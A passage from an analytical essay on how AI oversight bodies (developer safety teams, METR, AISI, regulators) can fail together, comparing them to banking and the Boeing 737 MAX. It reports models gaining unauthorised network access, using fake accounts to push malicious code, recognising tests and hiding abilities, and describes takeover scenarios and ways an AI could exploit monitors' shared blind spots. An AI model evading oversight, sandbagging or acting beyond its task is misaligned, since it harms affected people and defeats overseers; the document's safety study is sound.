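Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for such events among alignment techniques, which are ways of getting an AI system to behave as its developers intend. They chose seven:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they like more common.
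- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces the human raters with a model that follows written principles.
- In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model learns from the imperfect judgements of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that it will end up doing better than the supervisor.
- In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner.
- In representation engineering, researchers find the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken it.
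- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker models, and a new model learns from the combined result.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

Human feedback is now a routine part of training, but Dung and Mai knew of no leading system trained by iterated amplification.

They then judged whether each technique might fail under seven conditions. A technique "may fail" if its chance of failing is too large to ignore:

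| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| What a model learns from alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | – |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early on to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | – |
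| Training on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other ways | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| AI models collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Developers cannot or will not bear the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |

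The condition in the top row is the most widely shared. For example, a model might learn to be honest only in situations that resemble its training, and six of the seven techniques have no reliable defence against that.

If a developer combines human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, any one of five conditions could, by these ratings, make all three fail. The three methods share these weaknesses because each adjusts a model that has already learned most of its abilities, and each relies on someone being able to judge the model's work. Adding debate reduces the five conditions to four, because a good opponent might expose a model that is only pretending. If the developer also adds representation engineering, only the condition in the top row could still make all five methods fail.

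Scientist AI would close that gap, since it doesn't depend on alignment training. Scientist AI and iterated amplification differ most from commonly used techniques, but both would be expensive, and a company that adopted either might fall behind its competitors. Debate and representation engineering are cheaper and have nearly opposite weaknesses, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them.

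Dung and Mai based all these ratings on their own judgement, not on measured failures. They call the analysis highly exploratory, and it isn't entirely consistent. They say in their discussion that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but in their table they rate it as prone to neither.

A shared condition raises the chance that each technique fails, as a hard input does in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software, but it doesn't make any failure certain. Two techniques with the same entries in the table could still fail on different occasions, and nobody knows how often they would.

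### Visible reasoning

Dung and Mai left out tests and monitoring, the methods overseers use most. Much testing and monitoring depends on a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer or act. A person or another model can read it and may find a harmful plan before the model carries it out.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers typically use one advanced model to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. OpenAI monitors its coding agents this way. Outside assessors also rely on this written reasoning. When METR assessed four developers in early 2026, the developers gave it access to their internal models' chains of thought.

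AISI's pre-release tests suggest that models' written reasoning is becoming a worse source of evidence. Newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and when asked, they are better at controlling what the reasoning shows. AISI also says that other methods cannot yet fully replace this evidence.

The institute had expected some of this. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

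Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that a model's ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from vast amounts of text. All the leading developers are trying to improve pretraining. If the finding holds for their models too, safety teams, evaluators and institutes will all lose some of the evidence they get from models' written reasoning over the same few years.

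This decline is at least gradual, and people are measuring it, so overseers have more warning than the Fukushima operators had once the tsunami was on its way. The warning only helps if overseers find something else to rely on.

### A benchmark everyone used

A benchmark is a standard set of problems that lets people compare models. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems, each with automatic tests that check whether a solution works. OpenAI released it in 2024, after software developers screened the problems for faults. OpenAI used it partly to assess safety, as one indication of how much a model could do on its own. Other AI developers quoted their scores on it when they announced new models, and the collection of ready-made tests for AISI's software includes a version of it.

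In February 2026 OpenAI said the SWE-bench Verified benchmark had lost its value. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, explains in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that models had seen some of the problems during training and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

Remembering answers makes a model look more capable than it is, and tests that wrongly reject correct answers make it look less capable, so it is hard to say whether a particular score was too high or too low. But an outside evaluator who repeated a developer's test would have repeated its faults, and the matching scores would have looked like confirmation.

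The damage to oversight was probably small, because overseers had other ways to measure programming ability. METR, for example, uses its own set of tasks to estimate the length of the jobs a model can complete. Overseers have fewer alternatives to reading a model's visible reasoning.

### Where overseers get their evidence

Almost everything anyone knows about an unreleased model starts with its developer. The developer's safety team can see the training records, internal test results and logs of what the model has done inside the company, but the public cannot, because some of this information would help competitors or criminals. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents access for outside evaluators as a substitute for full publication.

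The evaluators negotiate the terms of that access. In early 2026 METR studied the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies could decide which non-public evidence the report disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control. METR also collected its own evidence by testing the models and surveying 349 researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI at work.

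AISI mostly runs its own tests, so it depends less on developers' accounts of the results. But British law does not require developers to take part, and developers that take part decide when AISI gets the model.

A regulator such as the EU's AI Office can demand information from developers, test models itself, or appoint independent experts to test them. But it usually starts from documents the developer wrote. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice send the office a report on the risks of their most capable models, and the code also expects most of them to bring in outside evaluators. The office may therefore read a developer's report alongside an outside evaluator's review based on that same report.

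### The same methods and tools

Overseers also share tests. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, and by June 2026 it was releasing other parts of the system behind its evaluations. It has also agreed to cooperate with the governments of Germany and Australia, and in late 2024 it tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI jointly with its American counterpart. Sharing saves work and makes results easier to compare, and a popular program has more users to find its bugs. But a mistake in a shared test affects everyone who uses it.

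A shared supplier has already caused trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The same outside partner had built all four of the tests involved. Claude was supposed to be in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

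Anthropic found three of the incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 test records. The search missed a set of records that contained the fourth incident. Staff found that set in August while preparing files for METR, so METR's request exposed the gap in Anthropic's search before METR had looked at the files.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding the known cases again is reassuring, but Claude could still have missed a kind of misbehaviour that it fails to recognise in its own records, since models tend to share mistakes even with models from other companies.

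Claude also reviewed Anthropic's August risk assessment, and Anthropic published the review as part of the assessment. Outsiders use similar tools. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), a personal view from a METR employee, mentions prompts that METR wrote for one of its investigations. Inspect lets users have one model mark another's answers. The most capable models for such work come from the companies under review.

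The lack of agreed methods may matter even more than the overlap in tools. Cotra argues that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether their training has just taught the models to do well on them. An evaluator who doubts a developer's test may have no better one to use.

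### Money, people and time

AI companies now pay for some of the outside checking of their work. In September 2026 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

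METR has traditionally accepted free model access and computing credits from developers, but not payment for its evaluations. Its critics worry more about personal ties than about money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

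The field is small, so some of the same people have worked in several kinds of organization. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Geoffrey Irving, who became AISI's chief scientist, both used to work at OpenAI. That background gives people expertise the job requires, and it doesn't show that anyone has softened a conclusion. More likely, people trained in the same places worry about the same dangers and overlook the same ones.

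A release date puts everyone who tests a model under pressure at the same time. METR had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 before the company released it in April 2025. A safety team and an outside evaluator working towards the same date may both skip the slowest tests, which could be the ones that would have found a problem.

The table brings these overlaps together. It describes typical arrangements, and individual bodies differ:

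| | Developers' safety teams | Outside evaluators | Government institutes | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The company's records and tests | The company's records, plus tests and surveys of their own | Mostly their own tests | The company's reports, plus anything they demand or test |
| Who decides on access | The company | The company, by agreement | The company, by agreement | The law |
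| Test methods | Their own and public ones | Their own and public ones | Their own, some of them free for anyone to use | Often other bodies' |
| AI tools | The company's own models | Developers' models | Developers' models | Little public information |
| Who pays | The company | Donors or the company | Taxpayers | Taxpayers |
| Staff | A small field of specialists | The same field, with some former developer staff | The same field, with some former developer staff | Officials and some specialists |
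| Deadlines | The release date | Often the release date | Often the release date | Legal time limits |

Funding differs most between the columns. Evidence differs less than it seems to, because even when an institute runs its own tests, the developer has to supply the model. Regulators look the most independent on paper, but there is hardly any record of how the AI Office uses its powers, because it could only begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026.

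### The Boeing 737 MAX

A chain of approvals like this has failed in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Under international agreements, regulators in other countries *validated* the FAA's certificate by examining selected points and accepting its findings on the rest. Two of the aircraft then crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

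In both crashes, a sensor gave a false reading, and a flight-control program called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an MCAS malfunction. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced this sensor fault, which also set off several other warnings in the cockpit.

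The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, completed in October 2019 by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function, so the agency's specialists could not easily see what the program could do. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had also withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots.

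Boeing, the FAA and the Indonesian regulator all approved the 737 MAX. But all three relied largely on the same Boeing assumption when judging how pilots would cope with a faulty MCAS.

There were good reasons for the arrangement. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone else, and the FAA's acting head told the US Senate in 2019 that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. An expert committee appointed by the US transport secretary found the system effective in 2020 and recommended improving rather than replacing it. If every country repeated every certification, most of the extra checks would reveal no new problems.

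The foreign regulators could still act separately once they had evidence that didn't come from Boeing. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the European regulator grounded it a day before the FAA did. The European regulator later did its own review and let the aircraft fly again about two months after the FAA.

### Why METR agreed with Anthropic

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic shows what an outsider can add when the developer has supplied the evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the risk of a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend. In it, the company raised its rating of this risk from very low to low.

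Part of Anthropic's case is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately designed training to go wrong, the way it trained the models in question, and its tests of their alignment. It considers each of these enough to make hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Its combined conclusion is stronger than any one reason supports, which is reasonable only to the extent that the four would not all be wrong for the same reason.

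Suppose, for example, that there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and that four checks each pass every aligned model but also pass half of the misaligned ones. If the checks err independently, a model that passes all four has a 1.5% chance of being misaligned. If all four miss the same models, the chance is 11%, the same as after one check. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test might pass several checks in this way. Anthropic acknowledges in its report's limitations that test awareness may be more common than it believes.

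Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this case for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

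The two grounds for agreement can fail separately, so METR's review adds more than a second endorsement. A model that is too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe even if every alignment test has missed something. But this argument stops holding as models improve, and it assumes that they aren't hiding important abilities from their testers. Anthropic's report also lists this possibility among its limitations.

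METR could not check the facts. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to cut any part of the review or stop its publication. It made no cuts, and METR changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

The internal version did affect METR's view. It included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of only the public report would have thought too highly of the monitoring. METR in turn could not know about anything the internal version left out.

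Access has since improved. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access comparable to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto what they publish.

METR also spent from August to October studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public and private versions of the company's risk report differed on this point. Anthropic publicly described a large speed-up that fell short of doubling the pace, while in the private version its central estimate was just below 2x and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators.

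METR was free to reach its own conclusions from this material. But its public report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. Another evaluator could therefore adopt METR's conclusion but not check it, much as foreign regulators adopted the FAA's.

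### Disagreements between overseers

No published study appears to have measured how strongly the errors of different oversight bodies are correlated. Such a study would need many cases in which several bodies had judged the same system separately, and a way to find out later which had been wrong. Engineers had hundreds of pump failures to work with, but AI oversight has produced a few dozen public reviews at most, and usually no later event shows which bodies were right.

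The disagreements on record are the best evidence available, since bodies that simply copied one another would not disagree. Five from 2026 involve Anthropic:

| 2026 | Who disagreed with Anthropic | What they disagreed about |
|---|---|---|
| March | METR | Whether tests of Claude Opus 4.6 would have caught misalignment |
| May | METR | Whether a report on automated research supported its conclusion |
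| October | METR | Why the risk from misalignment was low |
| October | AISI | Why newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 |
| November | METR | Whether models had crossed a warning threshold |

In March, METR (2026) accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. But it doubted the alignment tests, partly because the model might have recognised them and partly because they had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which was evidence that Anthropic did not control. According to the full review, METR could also draw on tests of several Claude models that it had run itself for other purposes.

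METR (2026) objected in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research. By November METR had seen far more, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

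AISI's disagreement with Anthropic arose from an incident in AISI's own tests. The institute had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI and Anthropic each investigated and published their findings together. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested. AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they more often detected that they were being tested.

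That difference matters to every overseer in the table. If the newer models behaved well only because they recognised the test, developers, evaluators and institutes that use similar tests would all be too optimistic about them.

The incident also interrupted an overseer's work. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and resumed most of its work around the end of September. AISI notes that several other organisations had similar incidents. If they had all paused testing at once, new models would have had fewer outside checks until the tests resumed.

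METR has taken some care to keep its disagreements visible. Anthropic has revised its reports after reading METR's comments, and METR has then revised its reviews, including its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This can improve both documents, but it also brings them closer to agreement. In March 2026 METR published its reviews of both the original and the revised report, and advised readers to use the review of the original.

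The five cases are good evidence that METR and AISI do not simply repeat what Anthropic tells them, and they count against Gyges's claim that METR cannot be a meaningful check. They are weaker evidence that overseers are independent of one another, because each case involves an overseer and the developer, and none shows METR and AISI reaching different verdicts on the same model. In three of its four cases, METR also accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was low or very low, so if that conclusion is wrong, both are wrong.

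## Does the account carry over from banks and machines to AI oversight?

When METR agrees with Anthropic that a risk is low, their agreement means more if the two could have been wrong for different reasons. Crockett wanted supervisors to treat banks as a portfolio for much the same reason. Extending this idea to the overseers of AI takes an argument with four premises:

1. A dangerous flaw leads to serious harm only if every overseer misses it.
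2. Overseers' misses have shared causes, beyond the fact that some flaws are hard for anyone to find.
3. Failures that happen together cost more than the same failures spread out.
4. Overseers can become more different from one another without becoming much worse.

If these premises are true, approving each overseer separately is not enough, and somebody should judge them as a set. The premises hold well enough to support that conclusion, but not to estimate the size of the risk.

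### Three overseers with a shared cause

Suppose a developer's safety team, an outside evaluator and a government institute each miss 10% of dangerous flaws, and any of them can stop a release. If their misses were independent, 0.1% of dangerous flaws would get past all three.

Now suppose 30% of each overseer's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as a standard test that models have learned to recognise. That cause makes all three miss the same 3% of flaws. Coincidental misses add 0.04%, so all three miss about 3% of flaws, or 30 times as many as if their misses were independent.

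| Change | Each overseer misses | All of them miss |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | 3.04% |
| Halve each overseer's separate misses | 6.5% | 3.00% |
| Halve the shared part, with separate misses making up the difference | 10% | 1.6% |
| Add seven overseers of the same kind | 10% | 3.00% |
| Add one equally good overseer that is independent of the others | 10% | 0.3% |

Halving the shared part nearly halves the number of flaws that get through, but an official who inspected the overseers one at a time would see no benefit. The official would praise an improvement from 10% to 6.5%, which would hardly make the public safer.

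This is the beta-factor model that engineers use for generators. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies it to auditors of AI agents and also concludes that adding similar auditors cannot reduce the share of missed faults below the shared part. The 30% here is invented.

### Who can stop a release

In the example, one objection is enough to block a model, but few overseers have that power. A developer's executives can withhold a model, and the EU's AI Office can require a developer to restrict or withdraw one, while METR and AISI can only advise.

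An adviser's warning prevents harm only if someone with authority acts on it. Suppose the safety team can stop a release but the other two can only advise, and executives ignore half of their warnings. Each adviser then fails to stop 55% of flaws, either because it misses them or because executives ignore its warning. Even if all these failures are independent, 10% × 55% × 55%, or 3%, of flaws get through. If executives instead ignore both advisers when under deadline pressure and neither otherwise, the figure rises to 5%, because the deadline is a common cause.

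Ghanem and Al-Bander make a similar allowance. They assume that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it catches, an outside firm paid by the organisation reports 90%, and an auditor appointed by a third party reports all of them. These figures are also assumptions, but they account for faults that are caught and not reported, which a count of overseers leaves out.

Some harm can also happen before most overseers have seen the model. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that developers often use models internally before releasing them, and that this use involves their most capable versions and is among the least regulated. At that stage, the developer's own staff may be the only overseers. The premise that harm requires every overseer to miss a flaw is therefore true of overseers who see a system in time and can block it, but it overstates how much protection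 the others provide.

### Shared causes or hard cases

Overseers could also miss the same flaws simply because those flaws are hard to find, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures. The difference matters because it determines how much good extra overseers do:

| Number of overseers | All miss, if a shared cause hides 3% of flaws | All miss, if flaws differ only in difficulty |
|---|---|---|
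| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 0.15% |

In the right-hand column, each flaw has its own chance of escaping an overseer, and that chance varies smoothly from flaw to flaw. If a flaw that is very hard to find escapes nine overseers, a tenth still has some chance of finding it, whereas a flaw hidden by a shared cause escapes them all. Comparing overseers only in pairs would not distinguish the two cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this with figures based on Kohli's panel of AI judges, where nine reviewers would all miss 4.6% of faults under one assumption and 0.9% under the other.

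The evidence suggests that AI judges' errors have shared causes. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which kept the effect of difficulty but broke any other link between judges. The average correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06, which suggests that difficulty explains little of it. The test probably understates the effect of difficulty, because Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and some items may be hard only for AI models.

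The direction of the mistakes is harder to explain by how difficult the items were. When all nine judges were wrong about how two sentences were related, about half of their mistakes were wrongly answering "contradiction", although that was the right answer for only 16.5% of items. This looks like a bias the models share.

*SynthAVE* (2026) used AI judges to check labels for online shopping. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. All the judges checked the same kind of material, so its general difficulty cannot easily explain why errors were more correlated within families.

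There are no such measurements for organisations, although the tests, evidence and deadlines they share give good reason to expect shared misses.

### Why failures at the same time cost more

When several overseers check the same AI system, failing together almost automatically does more harm than failing separately. A bank's failure hurts its owners and depositors even if every other bank survives, but an overseer who misses a flaw does little damage unless all the others miss it too.

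It is less obvious that many AI systems failing at once would be worse than the same systems failing one after another. Crockett argued that the acceptable chance of a banking crisis should be lower than that of one bank's distress, because a crisis costs the economy so much more. He cited International Monetary Fund estimates that the direct costs had exceeded 10% of national income in more than a dozen crises over the previous fifteen years.

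When systems fail at different times, people can also learn from the early failures. Suppose ten hospitals use AI systems with the same flaw. If one system fails first, the other nine hospitals can switch theirs off. If all ten fail on the same night, no neighbouring hospital can take the patients, and the warning comes too late to prevent irreversible harm.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the most extreme version of this. He imagines a society whose companies, police and armies depend on AI systems that nobody fully understands. Training favours whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence has a good reason to perform well. Developers could therefore produce such systems unintentionally, and the systems would be useful and look harmless as long as people could still replace them.

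Christiano argues that society might eventually depend on AI systems so heavily that it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". Influence-seeking systems would then have less reason to behave well. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might cause a few to fail. Others would then face situations increasingly unlike those they were trained for, and would fail too. This combines a common cause with contagion. Unlike after an ordinary accident, people would still face capable systems that they could not remove.

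Christiano also thinks the checks on such systems would have to be automated once the systems became more sophisticated than people. The automated checkers could develop the same tendency to seek influence. And if people were good at fixing small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that persuaded them to adopt stronger protection.

In the discussion under the post, Richard Ngo objected that the most influential AI systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. Ngo noted that every world leader could launch a coup on the same day, but that this is very unlikely unless they can coordinate. Wei Dai replied that strong coordination might not be necessary, since many military commanders seized power at around the same time during China's warlord era. Ngo later became more doubtful of the scenario because Christiano had not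 explained what would make a failure irrecoverable, including whether AI systems would need to control the military.

Researchers also disagreed about how likely a warning would be. Evan Hubinger, in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020), argued that advanced AI systems would probably be very similar to one another. If they were deceptive, they could wait for a good moment and act together, so the first visible failure might be one that people could not recover from. Rohin Shah answered that this assumed a sudden jump in ability. If abilities grew gradually, some systems should attempt lesser deceptions first, such as tricking a chief executive into handing over a company's money. Another participant pointed out that even gradual progress might give no warning if systems learned to judge their chances of success before they were able to succeed.

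Some small warnings have since appeared, as Shah expected, including Claude Mythos 5's attacks in AISI's tests, but they do not show that a more capable system would be as easy to catch.

Christiano's scenario is speculative, and in the discussion he said he thought people would most likely avoid such a catastrophe. But the premise does not depend on his scenario, because joint failure is worse than separate failures whenever some of the harm is hard to reverse and separate failures would have given people time to respond.

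### Different overseers or worse ones

An overseer that is much worse than the others can still improve the set if it is truly different from them and can stop a release. In the three-overseer example, suppose a new evaluator that has nothing in common with the other two overseers replaces the old one, which caught 90% of flaws. The set then lets fewer flaws through as long as the new evaluator catches more than about 13% of flaws.

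In practice, a new evaluator will have something in common with the others. Suppose it misses half the flaws that the shared cause hides and 30% of the rest. It is then about three times as likely to miss a flaw as the evaluator it replaced, but the evaluators together now miss 1.7% of flaws instead of 3%.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a more exact condition. It describes each monitor by which cases it can tell apart. Adding a monitor makes the set more discerning only if the new one distinguishes two cases that no existing monitor can tell apart. For example, if one monitor cannot tell a bug fix from a hidden backdoor, a second monitor with the same limitation does not help distinguish them, even if it is good at other things. A much simpler monitor would help if it could detect that the backdoor sends data to an unknown server.

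Achieving that much difference may be hard. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate from Kohli's results that up to 46% of the misses by judges from different companies could share a cause. In IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, the expected share for diverse electronic systems is roughly 0.5% to 5%. The comparison is only indicative, because Kohli's judges were answering short questions rather than auditing, but it suggests that using judges from different AI companies provides weak diversity.

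More distinctive methods can also be expensive, as Scientist AI and iterated amplification would be. Dung and Mai still argue that research should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over one that fails less often but in the same way as other techniques.

The premise is also weaker when overseers vote. A poor overseer with a veto can still catch a flaw that everyone else missed, but in a vote it can help defeat a better overseer. *SynthAVE*'s panel of 21 judges was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet it was more accurate than its best member, while Kohli's panel usually was not. So overseers can become more different without weakening the set, but this depends on how their opinions are combined into a decision.

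### Approvals in place of market prices

When banks are forced to sell assets, market prices fall and other banks that hold those assets lose money too. AI oversight has no market prices to spread losses in this way, so one overseer's mistake does not automatically weaken the others.

An approval can still spread from one overseer to another. Suppose the three overseers' misses are otherwise independent, but half the time the institute accepts the evaluator's verdict without checking the system. Then 0.55% of flaws get past all three, more than five times as many as if the institute always checked. Foreign regulators relied on the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX in a similar way. Unlike a loss passed along a chain of debts, a mistaken approval does not shrink as it spreads, and it may look more convincing after a second body endorses it.

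Mehta, who favours adapting bank rules to AI, lists other ways the comparison fails. Supervisors can check a bank's accounts because assets and debts have to balance, but no such rule applies to an AI system's abilities. Investors constantly reassess a bank's risk, which gives an early sign of trouble, but there is no equivalent for AI developers. AI also changes over weeks or months, whereas credit booms take years, so AI supervisors have less time to think.

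The most serious difference is that AI has no lender of last resort to step in, as the Bank of England did for gilts. Mehta sees no comparable way to contain a misaligned AI system once it has spread. Prevention therefore matters more than in banking, but Mehta acknowledges that borrowing the banks' ratios and buffers could give false assurance if nobody can measure what they refer to.

### A system that looks for the gap

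Unlike a tsunami that happens to flood the basement where a power station keeps its switchboards, a capable AI system with aims of its own might look for the flaw that all its overseers share.

In the three-overseer example, the shared cause hides 3% of flaws. If a system could work out in advance which flawed actions would be hidden, it could choose one every time, and its chance of getting past the overseers would be close to 100%. The 3% would only measure how many such actions it had to choose from. For this reason, Ghanem and Al-Bander report the worst case as well as the average. In their example, an internal audit that uses the same family of AI model as the system it checks catches an average of about 3% of faults across four kinds. But it misses every fault of two of those kinds, and an attacker would choose one of them.

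Mahran proves that a system can also hide its abilities. If it can tell apart everything its evaluator can and more, it can ignore the extra distinctions and answer as a weaker system would. Tests of behaviour can therefore show that a system has an ability, but they cannot show that it lacks one unless it cooperates. This matters because METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic was that the models' capabilities were limited.

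An AI system that can work out what its evaluators would miss can hide less when those evaluators differ. If it controls only one source of evidence, such as its written reasoning, it can hide only what the other sources also fail to reveal, as long as someone compares them. Mahran's proofs concern what is logically possible and do not show that any existing model could do this. Still, the possibility strengthens the case for judging overseers as a set. It also means that past failure rates could be a poor guide, because an AI system, unlike a pump, might change its behavior based on what it knows about its evaluators.

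### Blocking what is safe

Overseers can also make the same mistake of objecting to something harmless. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) raises the possibility that AI content monitors will converge on a mistaken view of what people should be free to say. If one website wrongly removes a post, its author can publish it elsewhere, unless every website's monitor makes the same mistake.

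Making overseers more different does not solve this if any one of them can block a system. Suppose each of the three overseers wrongly objects to 10% of safe systems, and 30% of those objections have a shared cause. Together they block 22.5% of safe systems. Halving the shared part reduced the dangerous flaws that got through from 3% to 1.6%, but it raises the share of safe systems blocked to 24.9%, because the overseers make more of their mistakes on different systems. If their mistakes were independent, they would block 27.1%.

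Ghanem and Al-Bander note that an auditor could catch every fault by flagging everything, so they want auditors to report both how often they catch real faults and how often they raise false alarms. A false alarm is usually easier to correct, since a developer can ask for another review, whereas a missed fault may already have done damage. But delay also does harm if the blocked system would have helped people.

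### Almost no record of failures

AI oversight has no failure records comparable to those engineers keep for pumps, and its failures are much harder to see. When two pumps fail together, the water stops, but when every overseer misses a flaw, nobody notices until it causes harm. A clean record could mean that the overseers are good, or that they share a blind spot that hasn't caused harm yet.

As a result, Ghanem and Al-Bander had to choose their numbers. In their model, an internal audit that uses the same family of AI model as the system it audits catches 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. With other plausible assumptions, the figure ranges from 2% to 15.7%. In every version they tried, an outside audit with a different model and tamper-proof records did far better in the worst case, but the gap varied widely. Arithmetic of this kind can show which arrangement is likely to be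 safer, but not yet whether any of them is safe enough.

### Overseers with different jobs

A critic could object that oversight bodies do different jobs and were never meant to back one another up. A regulator may check whether a developer has followed the law while an institute tests whether the developer's model can hack a network, so there would be no reason to multiply their chances of failure together.

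Where the overseers' jobs do not overlap, the objection is right, but the lack of overlap makes the situation worse. If each of three bodies looks for a different third of dangerous flaws and misses 10% of its share, then 10% of all flaws get through, not 0.1% or 3%. Someone has to look at the whole set to see which flaws have several overseers, which have one and which have none.

Safeguards with different jobs can also back each other up. The five levels of protection at a nuclear plant do different jobs, yet each backs up the one before it. And bodies with different jobs may still depend on the same evidence. If a developer's records omit an incident, the regulator, the evaluator and the institute may all do their jobs properly and still not learn about it.

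### Agreement because a system is safe

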